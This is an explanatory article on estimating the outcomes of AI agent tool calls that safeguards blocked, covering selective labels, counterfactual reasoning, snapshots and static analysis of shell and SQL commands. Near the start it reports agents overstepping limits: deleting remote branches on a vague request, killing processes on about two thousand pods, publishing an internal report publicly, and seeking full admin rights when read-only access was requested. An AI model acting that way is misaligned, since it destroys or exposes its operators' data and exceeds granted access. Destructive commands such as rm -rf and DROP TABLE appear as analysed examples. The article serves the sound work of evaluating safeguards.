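# Computing what a blocked AI agent action would have done: dry runs, static analysis, diffs and their limits

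## Why blocked actions have no observed outcome, and why tool calls are a special case

An AI agent is a software system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, using tools as needed to reach a goal. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses similar wording. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and they edit code, query databases, send messages and manage servers. Some of these actions do damage, so developers add a check that can block an action before it runs. Nobody sees what a blocked action would have done, so anyone who wants to know how much harm the check prevented, or how much useful work it obstructed, has to reason about an event that never happened. But for many actions of software agents, a computer can work out part of that event without letting it happen.

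### Agents, tool calls and approvers

A language model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it makes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies the details, such as "delete file" and the file's location. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models do not run these operations themselves. Separate code carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. For most tools, that code belongs to whoever deploys the agent, and it repeats the cycle until the model stops making tool calls.

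A safeguard here means any mechanism that can stop a tool call after an agent proposes it and before it takes effect. The approver is the part of the safeguard that decides whether to stop the call, and it may be a fixed rule, a second model or a person clicking "approve". A blocked action is a tool call that a safeguard stopped.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are named lines of work in git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code, and they can exist both on a programmer's own machine and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a delete command. Auto mode, a safeguard that uses a language model as the approver,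 is meant to block a call like this one. The request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. In the article's design, the approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the output of earlier tools. It would therefore judge the deletion without the list of branches the agent had just retrieved.

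Approvers of this sort are now common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of the company's plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026. The same announcement describes three incidents that auto mode "prevented" inside the company. In the first, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units that run software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the second, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the third, after a request for read-only access to billing, the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control.

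All three descriptions may well be right, but "prevented" is a claim about an outcome nobody observed. It depends on knowing what such commands do and what was running or stored at the time.

### The judge who never finds out

Researchers who study court decisions met this problem before there were AI agents to block. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as a main example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court learns whether the defendant would come back for the hearing only if the defendant is released. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are "selective" when only the cases that someone allowed to proceed have them.

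More records of the same kind do not solve the problem, because the released defendants are not a random sample. Judges release the people they expect to return. A model trained on those people therefore estimates how likely defendants are to return given that a judge already expected them to, which is narrower than its users think (De-Arteaga et al., 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). That estimate is of little help with the defendants whom judges detain.

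*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania's courts between 2016 and 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear, compared with 0.01% of those denied bail, mostly because of escapes and deaths. The second figure is misleading because guards brought these defendants to court, so it doesn't measure how often they would have failed to appear if released.

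The two researchers then tried five ways of dealing with the missing outcomes:

- keep the labels as they stand, as if every detained defendant would have appeared;
- mark every detained defendant as a failure to appear, as if the judges were always right;
- drop the detained defendants from the data;
- drop them, and give more weight to released defendants who resemble them;
- give each detained defendant the outcome typical of the 52 most similar released ones.

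Each option is intuitively reasonable but relies on an assumption that nobody can verify. The choice of option changed the trained models' predictions, sometimes by more than changing the type of model did.

The same problem arises whenever a decision prevents its own outcome from being observed. A lender that never approves applicants without a credit history cannot tell which of them would have repaid, as *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) points out. One remedy the paper examines is to approve a random share of the applicants who would otherwise be rejected and see whether they repay. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use the differences in leniency between judges, because a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for defendants whom a strict judge would have detained.

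Both remedies need someone to let risky cases go ahead. A lender can absorb a few bad loans to gain information. Letting through a random share of the commands that would wipe a production database is much harder to justify, and few operators would agree to it.

### Two outcomes and one log

For any proposed call, let Y(1) be the outcome if the safeguard allows it and Y(0) the outcome if the safeguard blocks it. Both are well defined before the decision, but only one ever happens. The effect of an action on a particular thing is the difference between two such outcomes, and nobody can observe both on the same thing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The harm that a block prevents is the harm in Y(1) minus the harm in Y(0), but for a blocked action Y(1) is counterfactual and never observed.

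In lending, the outcome under refusal is trivial, since an applicant without a loan cannot default on it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, therefore treats that outcome as known and sets it aside. (D'Amour numbers the decisions the other way round, with 0 for approval.) With agents, Y(0) needs more care because the agent continues after the refusal. Auto mode returns the denial with an instruction to look for a safer path, and hands over to a human after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the agent similarly proposes a revised action from the same state. Y(0) can therefore be a harmless alternative, a question to the user, or the same damage by another route. Unlike Y(1), it can be observed, because it happened.

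Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 tool calls in a week, allows 950 and blocks 50. Ten of the allowed calls are harmful, and we optimistically assume that all the harm from allowed calls is discovered.

| Decision | Y(1) is harmful | Y(1) is harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Blocked | unknown | unknown | 50 |

The approver's precision is the share of its blocked calls that would have done harm, which is the first unknown cell divided by 50. It could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the log would be the same whether none or all of the 50 blocked calls would have done harm. The approver's recall, the share of all harmful calls that it blocked, could be anything from 0% (none of 10) to 83% (50 of 60).

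Nor does replaying the log through a better approver help much. Suppose that a new approver would have let through 20 of the 50 blocked calls. If those 20 were harmless, the new approver is an improvement, and if they were harmful it is a menace. D'Amour sets out how wide this uncertainty is, drawing on bounds that Ben-Michael and colleagues derived. With one live decision-maker and nothing else known about the cases, the gap between the best and the worst possible verdict on the newcomer is

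(1 + ℓ) × Pr(live system denied, new system would approve),

where ℓ is the cost of a wrongful denial relative to a wrongful approval. With the two errors equally costly, ℓ is 1 and the gap comes to 2 × 0.02, or 0.04 on a scale where letting one harmful call in every hundred through costs 0.01. The ten harmful calls that the old approver missed account for only 0.01. So the part that nobody knows is four times as large as the harm that everybody saw. Developers get round this today mainly by scoring approvers on calls that people or models have labelled, but somebody still has to decide what those labels should be.

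### Why a tool call is not a defendant

Holland described two ways around the fundamental problem. The statistical approach estimates an average effect over many cases, some treated and some not, instead of the effect in a single case. Bail researchers mostly have to use this approach. The scientific approach relies on things behaving the same way each time. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch in a dark room and sees the light come on feels entitled to say that it would have stayed off otherwise.

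That confidence rests on assumptions, which Holland spells out. One option is to assume that the response does not depend on when the test takes place and that an earlier test does not affect a later one. Another, called unit homogeneity, is to assume that two separate objects would respond identically, so an experimenter can treat one, leave the other alone and compare them. Laboratory scientists prepare their specimens carefully to make this plausible, but they cannot prove it. If the light had been flickering by itself all evening, the claim about the switch would be much weaker.

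Nobody can compute what a detained defendant would have done if released, because there is no second copy of the person to release and no known rule that predicts three months of conduct from a criminal record and a home address. The change that many tool calls would make follows from the rule for the operation and the state of the system just before it, and an engineer can often obtain both. For example, moving $200 between two accounts lowers one balance by $200 and raises the other by the same amount, and dropping a column from a database table removes that column's value from every row. An engineer can also copy a disk or a database bit for bit, which is a closer match than any two laboratory specimens.

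In the branch deletion example, the agent's pattern and the server's list of branches determine which branches would have been deleted. Git's history then determines which commits were on no other branch there. We can work out both without deleting anything, but git's rules don't determine whether a colleague still needed those commits or had a copy on a laptop.

Not every tool call is this transparent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard that checks calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the guard stopped 1,702 calls, none of which ran. When agents did the tasks without the guard, at least 33 calls that the policy forbids ran and changed the simulation's state, so researchers can observe Y(1) in a simulation. But the paper's breakdown of stopped calls also includes a category for tools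 whose effect the guard cannot determine, such as shell commands. A shell command is a line of text that can start almost any program on a machine. Predicting its effect therefore requires modeling whichever program it starts, whereas a tool that does one thing has only one rule to model.

Engineers already have several ways to work out what a call that did not run would have done, and most of them are much older than AI agents. Static analysis examines the text of a command or program to determine what it can do, without running it. A dry run is a mode in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it. For example, `git push`, which sends changes to a server and can also delete branches there, has a dry-run mode. A snapshot is a saved state of a system that an engineer can restore or use to start a copy. A diff records the differences between the states before and after an action.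 An engineer can run the blocked call in a copy started from a snapshot and take the diff, which shows the change the call would have made, provided that the copy behaves as the original would have.

A computed label is an outcome assigned to a blocked action in one of these ways. The usefulness of such labels depends on their coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of blocked actions that can be given a computed label, and fidelity is how closely the computed effect matches what the live system would have done. Both matter, because even accurate labels leave most of the table's bottom row empty if they cover only a tenth of the blocked actions, and inaccurate labels fill it with wrong numbers.

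Even a perfect computed label may describe only part of Y(1), because Y(1) includes both a call's direct effect on the system it acts on and its downstream effects through people and other systems. Anthropic's three incidents differ a good deal in how much of the outcome is direct. For the mass kill, the list of processes and the jobs that depended on them would account for much of the loss. For the report that nearly went onto a public site, the direct effect would have been one new page with known text, and the consequences would have depended almost entirely on who read it. Publication, like a payment or a sent email, also has effects outside the system that an engineer can copy or roll back. How much of Y(1) can computation recover, and which parts does it leave unknown?

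## Splitting the outcome into what can be computed and what cannot

Two formulas separate the part of Y(1) that an engineer can often calculate from the part that depends on how others respond. One gives the direct effect:

D = f(s, a, u)

The change a call makes is D = f(s, a, u), where s is the state of the system just before the call, a is the call with all its details, and f is the rule that determines the change. The last term, u, is the input that arrives while the call runs, such as the time, random numbers, network replies and other users' changes. In the branch deletion, s is the server's branches and their history, a is the delete command with its pattern, u includes anything a colleague pushed in the same second, and D is the set of branches the command would have deleted.

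The other formula gives the harm:

H = h(D, r)

Here r is everything people and connected systems do in response, including the agent's next steps, and h is the rule that turns the change and the responses into an amount of harm. If a colleague still has the lost commits on a laptop and pushes them back the same day, H is small even though D was not.

Blocking a call affects the two formulas very differently. The state s exists whether or not the call runs, and most of u still arrives because clocks tick and other users keep working. But nobody responds to a deletion that never happened, so a blocked call has no r to record.

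D is the change that the system actually commits, which can differ from what the agent asked for. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, separates the request an agent sends, the lasting change the remote service makes, and the business result the task was for. An agent that sends a charge, gets no reply and sends it again has made two requests, but the customer may have paid once or twice. D also depends on what one counts as part of the system. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which tested ways of undoing agents' actions, counted git's branch positions, staged files, working files and markers of an unfinished merge, but left out git's log of earlier branch positions. A claim that two states are identical covers only the items included in the comparison.

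### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a general procedure for questions about what would have happened. It starts from a structural causal model, which contains background variables that nothing in the model explains, and functions that compute every other variable. Fix the background values and everything else follows. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives the procedure in three steps:

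1. Abduction: use the evidence to update one's beliefs about the background variables.
2. Action: replace the equation for the thing one wants to change with a fixed value, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome in the modified model.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a toy clinic where a hidden number U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, determines each patient's treatment and whether they recover. Doctors give treatment B to patients whose U is below 0.8 and treatment A to the rest. Patients on A recover if U is below 0.4, and patients on B recover if U is below a lower cut-off, say 0.3. To work out whether A would have helped a patient who received B and did not recover, we start with abduction, which narrows U to between 0.3 and 0.8. The action step switches the treatment to A. In the prediction step,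 the patient recovers only if U is below 0.4, which covers a fifth of the remaining range, so the probability of recovery is 20%. The true answer for this patient is either yes or no, and the 20% reflects the doctors' ignorance of U.

Bail researchers cannot get past that point because they cannot observe a defendant's U. For a blocked tool call, the background variables are s and u, which a snapshot and some logs can record, so abduction only requires looking them up. The action step changes the approver's "block" to "allow", and the prediction step runs f once. If f is known and s and u are recorded, D can be calculated exactly, without probabilities.

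Gaps in the record don't necessarily prevent this computation. If the log doesn't show whether a colleague's push would have reached the server before or after the deletion, D has two possible values, and an engineer can compute both. They will usually be nearly the same.

Raghavan and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* takes as a basic constraint that a unit can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. Even if a doctor could reverse a drug's effect, the patient might have developed a tolerance. Copies of a database snapshot have a further advantage over patients because this constraint doesn't apply to them, since each copy can receive a different command.

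The copies do need the same u, though. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a dice game in which you can't work out how a different move would have turned out unless you know whether the die would have landed the same way. The same problem occurs in software. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that byte-identical snapshots could still diverge from the live run until they also restored the position in the stream of random numbers.

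Other users' actions can matter even more than randomness. The manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, gives the example of a table with two websites, one with 9 hits and one with 10. One user adds a hit to both. Before that change is final, another user issues a command to delete every site with 10 hits. One site has 10 hits before the update and the other has 10 after it, yet under the default settings the command deletes nothing. It selects the site that had 10 hits, waits for the update to finish, and then skips that site because it now has 11. It had already skipped the other site, which had 9 hits when the command checked it. Anyone who computed D from the table as it was before or after the update, without accounting for the update's timing, would predict one deletion instead of none.

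### Four conditions inside the word "deterministic"

People tend to lump four conditions together under the word "deterministic", and a tool call can meet some of them but not others. Engineers often conclude that they can compute a tool's effect because they consider the tool deterministic, but this may not follow.

One condition is that the same inputs give the same result. Almost any program meets it if everything in u is included, so in practice somebody must be able to list all the inputs and hold them fixed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop where each tool's result depends only on the stored state and the arguments, so they can rebuild any earlier moment of a run and check that each tool's reply is the same, byte for byte. Real databases are less strict. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories*, a function is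 "volatile" unless its author declares otherwise, meaning that it may return different results for the same arguments and may modify the database. The agent's own randomness doesn't prevent us from computing D. A language model might propose a different call if it ran again, but a is the call it did propose, which is already in the log. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) likewise requires a replay to reproduce the system's state but not the model's exact words.

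Computing an outcome also requires access to the rule that produces it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that a call to book a flight is a single step for the agent but a whole workflow for the airline, and the caller cannot see how deep that workflow goes. The workflow may be perfectly repeatable and still be impossible to predict from outside. Access does not require understanding, because an engineer who has the program can run it without reading the code.

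Computing the outcome also requires a record of the system's state at the time of the call. The loss from deleting a folder, for example, depends on what was in it at that moment, and a listing made an hour later may show different contents. Saving the entire system before every call takes a lot of time and storage, so it helps to know which parts a call can read or write. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes that each tool declare a "footprint" of the resources it reads and writes. The footprint of a tool that updates a calendar event is that one event, while the footprint of a search is all events. An argument that is still unknown at the time of analysis counts as "anything".

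Finally, an effect may stay inside the system or reach outsiders. *Cordon* (2026), a design for running agents' tools as transactions, separates local changes, which the system can roll back, from effects that outsiders can see once they go through. But some local changes survive a rollback. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the counters that number new rows keep their new value even if the transaction that advanced them fails, so even a cancelled trial run can leave a trace.

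Computing D requires repeatability, the rule and the state. Whether the effect stays inside determines how much of the direct effect D covers, and whether anyone can safely run the call to find out. Here is how six common calls compare.

| Call | Same inputs, same result? | Rule available? | State recordable? | Stays inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files on a local disk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the folder syncs elsewhere |
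| SQL update with triggers | Yes, with clock and random draws fixed | Yes, including the triggers' code | Yes | Unless a trigger contacts another service |
| Schema change, such as dropping a column | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though programs that use the column may then fail |
| Transfer in a company's own ledger | Yes, given the order of competing transfers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email | For the outgoing message only | For the sender's server only | Not the recipient's filters or mailbox | No |
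| Web purchase | Hard to tell from outside | No | Not the seller's stock, prices or fraud checks | No |

SQL is the standard language for database commands, and a trigger is code that the database runs automatically when certain rows change. The triggers belong to f even though the command doesn't mention them. An engineer can usually compute D in full for the first four calls. For the email, the computable part is one message with known text going to known addresses. For the purchase, the computable part is little more than the order form, because the price might have changed or the seller might have refused the card.

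This ordering differs from the more familiar ordering by reversibility. *Atomix* (2026), another transaction system for agents, groups refundable purchases with file edits and database writes because the runtime can compensate for all of them. It groups money transfers with emails, which it holds back until the end. But a transfer between two accounts in a ledger the company runs is among the easiest outcomes to compute, and a refundable purchase is among the hardest. Deleting a file that has no backup is irreversible but entirely predictable. Two of Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration also matter for prediction, namely a full record of the prior state and no outsider having seen the change. The third, that whoever wants to undo the action has the authority to write the old state back, has no bearing on prediction.

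A tool's name isn't enough to place it in the table, because the same operation can behave differently in different places. Deleting a file from a remote store that the agent's operator does not control, an example in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), is much more like sending the email than deleting the local file. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a database query starting with SELECT can call a function that does more than read. They also compared labels for 481 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. For 118 of them, about a quarter, the label derived from the tool's own published hints differed from the one in the researchers' draft registry. It is unclear which label was right in each case.

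### Inputs that depend on the action

Using recorded inputs to compute a counterfactual assumes that the inputs would have been the same if the call had gone ahead. Decision problems in which this holds have a well-developed theory. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) studies systems where the next state is a known function of the current state, the action and an outside input, and where the action does not affect the outside inputs. Its main case is a cloud provider deciding which physical machine should host each customer's virtual machine. To a first approximation, where the provider places one customer's machine does not change what other customers request later, so the provider can replay last month's requests against any placement policy.

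Their simplest example is a sailor choosing between two routes before the wind is known.

| Wind | Probability | Route 1 takes | Route 2 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |

On average, route 2 is faster by 48. A sailor who took route 1 and recorded an east wind can work out that route 2 would have taken 1 instead of 100. If the sailor recorded a west wind, route 1 was faster by 1, despite the average. The sailor can reach either conclusion without an experiment because the wind is the same whichever route the boat takes.

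*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) examines a case where outside conditions do respond to the system's actions. In video streaming, an algorithm picks the quality of each few seconds of video according to network conditions. The usual offline test of a new algorithm replays download speeds recorded in real sessions. But those speeds depend partly on the old algorithm's choices, because a connection takes time to get up to speed, and an algorithm that requests small, low-quality pieces tends to record lower speeds on the same line.

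The error can be large enough to reverse a decision. Alomar and colleagues tuned an existing video-streaming algorithm and compared its stall rate with that of a standard algorithm. A conventional simulator predicted that the tuned version would stall 1.34 times as often as the standard one, but in live use it stalled 0.7 times as often. Their own simulator makes a weaker assumption, that the choice of video quality affects the measured speed but not the line's underlying capacity. It infers that capacity and replays it instead of the measured speed. This kept the error in predicted stall rates to at most 28%, compared with 49–68% for the conventional simulator. They needed data from a randomized trial, and they could check the predictions only for groups of users, since no one can observe the same session under two algorithms.

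The assumption that the recorded inputs would have stayed the same is safest for tool calls that are short and touch little. A deletion that takes ten milliseconds would have barely affected what other users did. One that locks a busy table for a minute would have delayed other users' transactions, and some users would have given up or tried again, so the recorded transactions differ from those that would have arrived. Inputs can also be missing from the log. If the blocked call would have downloaded and run a file, there is no recorded reply from the server because nobody sent the request. An engineer can fetch the file now, but it may have changed.

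The log after a blocked call can't substitute for the missing outcome either, because it records the world without the call. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026), which concerns faults in robots' commands, gives a similar warning that the next state in a replayed log results from the original command, not an altered one. So in practice, inputs that would have arrived regardless of the call belong in u, and anything that reacts to the change it makes belongs in r.

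### Simulated outputs and experimental scores

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, deal with a problem that has the same shape: an intermediate result that a computer can regenerate, followed by an outcome that it can't. They want to know how well different language models would serve the same users. Usage logs are misleading on this, because people who like concise prose choose a model known for it and then also rate it highly. So they divide the work. A simulator reruns each model on saved requests and produces the text that it would have written. A small experiment, which assigns models to users at random, supplies the scores. The value of model a for request x is then

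q(x, a) = average of score(x, M), with M drawn from the simulator's outputs for x and a

where score(x, M) is the average rating that an output M received for that request in the experiment. They prove that the simulator and the experiment suffice. The big log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise, but it isn't needed to make the estimate valid.

Both parts matter in practice. The paper's test on news summaries measured regret, which is how far the recommended model fell short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 logged cases, a method that used only experimental ratings had a regret of 0.0170 with 20 ratings and 0.0121 with 200. The regret of a method that used only the log fell from 0.0128 to 0.0123 when the log grew tenfold. Another test kept the summaries fixed and changed only the rule that turned quality scores into a reward, making it much stricter. The regret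 of the method that had ranked best overall more than tripled, from 0.0126 to 0.0423. In the terms used here, D stayed the same and a different h made H much harder to get right.

To apply this to blocked actions, D would take the place of the simulated text, and an operator would learn h by letting a random selection of calls run and recording the harm. The proof makes two assumptions that are hard to meet here. The first is that the simulated outputs fall within the range the experiment covered. An operator might gather enough cases of overwritten drafts, but not of wiped customer tables. The second is that there is a single round in which the user's hidden circumstances don't affect the output beyond what the saved request contains. This generally fails in longer interactions, as Jin and Syrgkanis note, and agents work in long interactions.

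Even the agent's own reaction can be hard to predict. Canale and Soulis restored 143 runs in their simulated shop to an earlier moment, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue, five times for each run. The state and the action were identical each time, and no people were involved. In 40 of the runs, the ending did not match the recorded one consistently enough for them to use the run.

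### One DELETE through every layer

Suppose a shop asks an agent to clean up stale accounts in its database. The agent issues a DELETE for all customers who have not logged in since a certain date, and a safeguard blocks the command.

The call a is one line of SQL that refers only to the customers table. An engineer takes a snapshot of the database from the moment of the block, which is s, and counts 41,200 matching rows. The database's structure is also part of s, and it includes a cascade rule that deletes a customer's orders when the customer's row is deleted. A second count finds 128,000 such orders. D is therefore 169,200 rows, about 76% of them in the orders table.

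The uncertain part, u, depends on whether some customers' logins would have reached the database before the deletion did. The deletion would have taken 40 seconds, and the logs show that 12 of the matching customers, with 37 orders between them, logged in during that time. Any whose login came first would no longer have matched, and so would not have been deleted. The engineer can't be sure of the order, because the deletion would itself have slowed the logins down. But D is still between 41,188 and 41,200 customers and between 127,963 and 128,000 orders, which is precise enough for almost any purpose.

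The customer table also has a trigger that passes each deleted address to a mailing service, which sends a message saying the account is closed. The engineer can compute how many messages would have gone out, to whom and with what text. Restoring the database would not have recalled those messages, because they would already have left the system. For the same reason, a test in a copy must have the mailing service disconnected. The number of customers who would have complained or left is part of r.

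We don't yet know whether the deletion would have been harmful. The 41,200 accounts might be left over from a test of the website's capacity, in which case the safeguard blocked legitimate work. The snapshot can probably settle this, because test accounts tend to have made-up addresses and no real payments. So part of the question about harm is a question about s.

Suppose the accounts are real. If someone notices within a day, the staff restore the rows from a backup at a cost of $5,000. If nobody notices until the shop has overwritten its backups, the order history is permanently lost, and refunds, tax records and lost customers cost $900,000. The expected harm is $49,750 if the chance of noticing too late is 5%, and $184,000 if it is 20%. Both figures use the same D, so the $134,250 difference comes entirely from not knowing how attentive the staff would have been.

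## Static analysis: working out the effect from the text of the call

In the stale-accounts example, the engineer worked out the effect of the DELETE from its text, the snapshot and the database's rules. Static analysis does this systematically.

### From a line of shell to a list of files

In 2015 an update script for Steam, a video-game store, deleted everything that some Linux users had permission to delete. The line responsible was `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, use it to introduce SaSh, a program that looks for dangerous effects in shell scripts before they run. Working out what such a line deletes takes four steps:

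1. Parse the line. It has a command, `rm`, which deletes things; two options, which tell it to include folders and not to ask; and one argument, made of a variable, a slash and a wildcard.
2. Expand the argument. The variable's value replaces its name, and the names of all matching items replace the wildcard. If STEAMROOT is `/opt/steam`, the result is a list of everything directly inside that folder.
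3. Resolve the paths. A relative name such as `build` depends on the current folder, and a folder in the path may be a link to somewhere else.
4. Apply the rule for the command. With these options, `rm` deletes each listed item and everything inside it, as far as the user's permissions allow.

The script was meant to set STEAMROOT to its own folder, which it found by cutting the file name off the path the user typed to launch it. When a user launched it as `update.sh`, there was no slash to cut at. The script tried to enter a folder called `update.sh`, failed, and left STEAMROOT empty. Step 2 then gives `/*`, which matches every top-level folder on the machine.

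Another, smaller problem with expansion is that the shell splits unquoted values at spaces. If a variable X contains `my path/`, the command `rm $X` tries to delete two things, `my` and `path/`.

SaSh has to cover every way someone might launch a script, but an engineer studying a blocked call needs the answer for only one launch. If the snapshot includes the shell's variables and current folder as well as the files, steps 2 and 3 are just lookups, and the list for a plain `rm` is exact.

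### May and must

Suppose the log records the blocked call, `rm -rf build "releases/$YEAR"`, but not the value of YEAR. The engineer knows only that it was either a four-digit year or empty. The `build` folder holds 300 files, and the `releases` folder holds 7,200 files across three folders, each named after a year.

A "may" analysis lists everything that the call could affect in at least one of the possible cases. Here it lists all 7,500 files, because an empty YEAR would have deleted the whole `releases` folder. A "must" analysis lists only what the call would affect in every possible case. That is the 300 files in `build`, since YEAR might have been a year with no folder. The true direct effect lies between the two:

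must list ⊆ D ⊆ may list

The lists also put lower and upper limits on the damage, if losing more is never better than losing less. This is usually true of files, but deleting a program's whole cache can be harmless when deleting half of it would make the program crash. The lower limit also assumes that the command would have run to the end. If it might have failed at the start, the must list is empty.

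The two limits can show whether a block prevented harm even when they are far apart. The deletion would have done little harm if someone can regenerate everything on the may list, and the block prevented a loss if the must list contains the only copy of something valuable. It is harder to tell in cases like the example, where the 300 certain deletions are of build files and the 7,200 possible ones are of releases.

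A may list can also overstate the worst case. If YEAR could not have been empty, the list would still contain all three release folders, although any single run could have deleted at most one of them.

### The same steps for a database

Suppose the shop uses PostgreSQL and the agent had proposed a schema change, `DROP TABLE customers CASCADE`, instead of the DELETE. Parsing gives the table's name. The database's catalog lists everything that depends on that table, including a foreign key, the rule that the customer number on an order must match a row in the customers table.

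The word "cascade" means different things in different commands, so the analysis has to apply the right rule for each.

| Command | Customers | Orders | Other users meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE of stale accounts, with the shop's cascade rule | Matching rows go | Those customers' orders go | Can read both tables and change other rows |
| `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` | All rows go | All rows go, even orders with no customer attached | Cannot read or write either table |
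| `DROP TABLE customers CASCADE` | The table goes | All rows stay, but the foreign key goes | Cannot read or write either table |

Dropping the table doesn't fire its delete triggers either, so the mailing service would not have sent anyone a notice that their account was closed. `DROP TABLE customers` doesn't include `CASCADE`, so PostgreSQL would have rejected it because the orders table depends on the customers table. Blocking the command would therefore have prevented only an error message, even though it looks like one of the worst things an agent could do to a shop.

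The last column of the table is based on the lock each command takes. The command determines the type of lock, but the length of the wait depends on the size of the database table and the live load.

Engineers already use checkers for migrations, the scripts that make schema changes. Squawk checks migrations for PostgreSQL, and strong_migrations does a similar job for the web framework Ruby on Rails. Both warn, for instance, about building an index in the ordinary way, which stops other users from writing to the table. The warning identifies the type of effect, but it is the same for a table with ten rows, where nobody would notice the lock, as for one with ten million. The engineer still needs the database to work out how large the effect would be.

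### Why no analysis is exact for every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect analyzer. It applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

To see why, consider a script that runs a calculation and then deletes the folder `src`. It deletes `src` only if the calculation ends. An analyzer that was always right about deletions could therefore determine, for any calculation, whether it ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

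The theorem still allows an analyzer to be exact for most of the commands that agents issue and to answer "maybe" for the rest. In practice, the bigger obstacle is that the relevant code often isn't in the call. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to clear out old build files and compile the project again. The build tool, make, follows a recipe for "clean" in a file called the Makefile. In one workspace, that recipe deletes only `build/`, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which contain the source code and its history.

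The command's text is identical in both workspaces. From that text alone, the must list is empty and the may list contains everything the user can write to, so the limits are useless. An approver that sees only the text has to treat the workspaces alike and will be wrong in one of them.

An engineer can solve this case by reading the Makefile, replacing the command with its recipe, and repeating the four steps. But a recipe can start a script, which can start a second script, which can start a compiled program whose source code nobody has. In their tests, Wu and colleagues hid harmful code at each of these levels.

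### Research on deriving effects from scripts

One way around the theorem is to analyze a simpler language. *On Static Verification of Puppet System Configurations* (Collard, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) does this for Puppet, a tool administrators use to describe the packages, files and accounts that a machine should have. The paper's checker, Rehearsal, translates each item of the description into a short, loop-free program of file operations. It then checks whether every order in which Puppet might apply the items gives the same result.

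The order can change the result. In one of their examples, Puppet has to install the programming language Go and remove Perl, but Go's package needs Perl. If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go brings Perl back. If it installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go.

Rehearsal also classifies each item's effect on each path, using categories close to must and may. A write is "definitive" if the item, unless it stops with an error, always leaves a folder at the path, always leaves a file with known contents, or always leaves nothing there. Otherwise, the item doesn't touch the path or its effect is indeterminate.

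Collard and colleagues tested Rehearsal on 13 real configurations, six of which had ordering bugs. The tool gave the right answer for all 13, in under two seconds each. They had also tried installing the items in different orders in separate containers and comparing the results, which took several hours for configurations with fewer than ten items.

Rehearsal leaves out configurations with embedded shell scripts, because such scripts can do anything to the file system. For other configurations, its answers depend on how accurately it models each package. It gets the list of files in a package from the package manager, so it misses any that the package's installation script creates.

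Researchers on the CoLiS project studied those installation scripts. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* counts 28,814 maintainer scripts in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. These scripts run with full administrator rights whenever someone installs, updates or removes a package, and a mistake can damage other software. In *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts*, Treinen cites a critical bug in which one package's script used a wildcard to delete files from a folder where other packages also kept files.

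CoLiS uses symbolic execution, which analyzes a script using symbols in place of values that aren't known in advance. Where the script could branch, the analysis follows both branches and records the condition for each. *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts* describes how the project combines this with "feature tree constraints", logical statements about what a tree of folders contains. For each route through a script, the result relates the file system before the script runs to the file system afterward, which is the rule f for that route. The project's tools found over 150 violations of Debian's policy that led to bug reports, and maintainers had fixed more than half of them by the time the researchers published the count.

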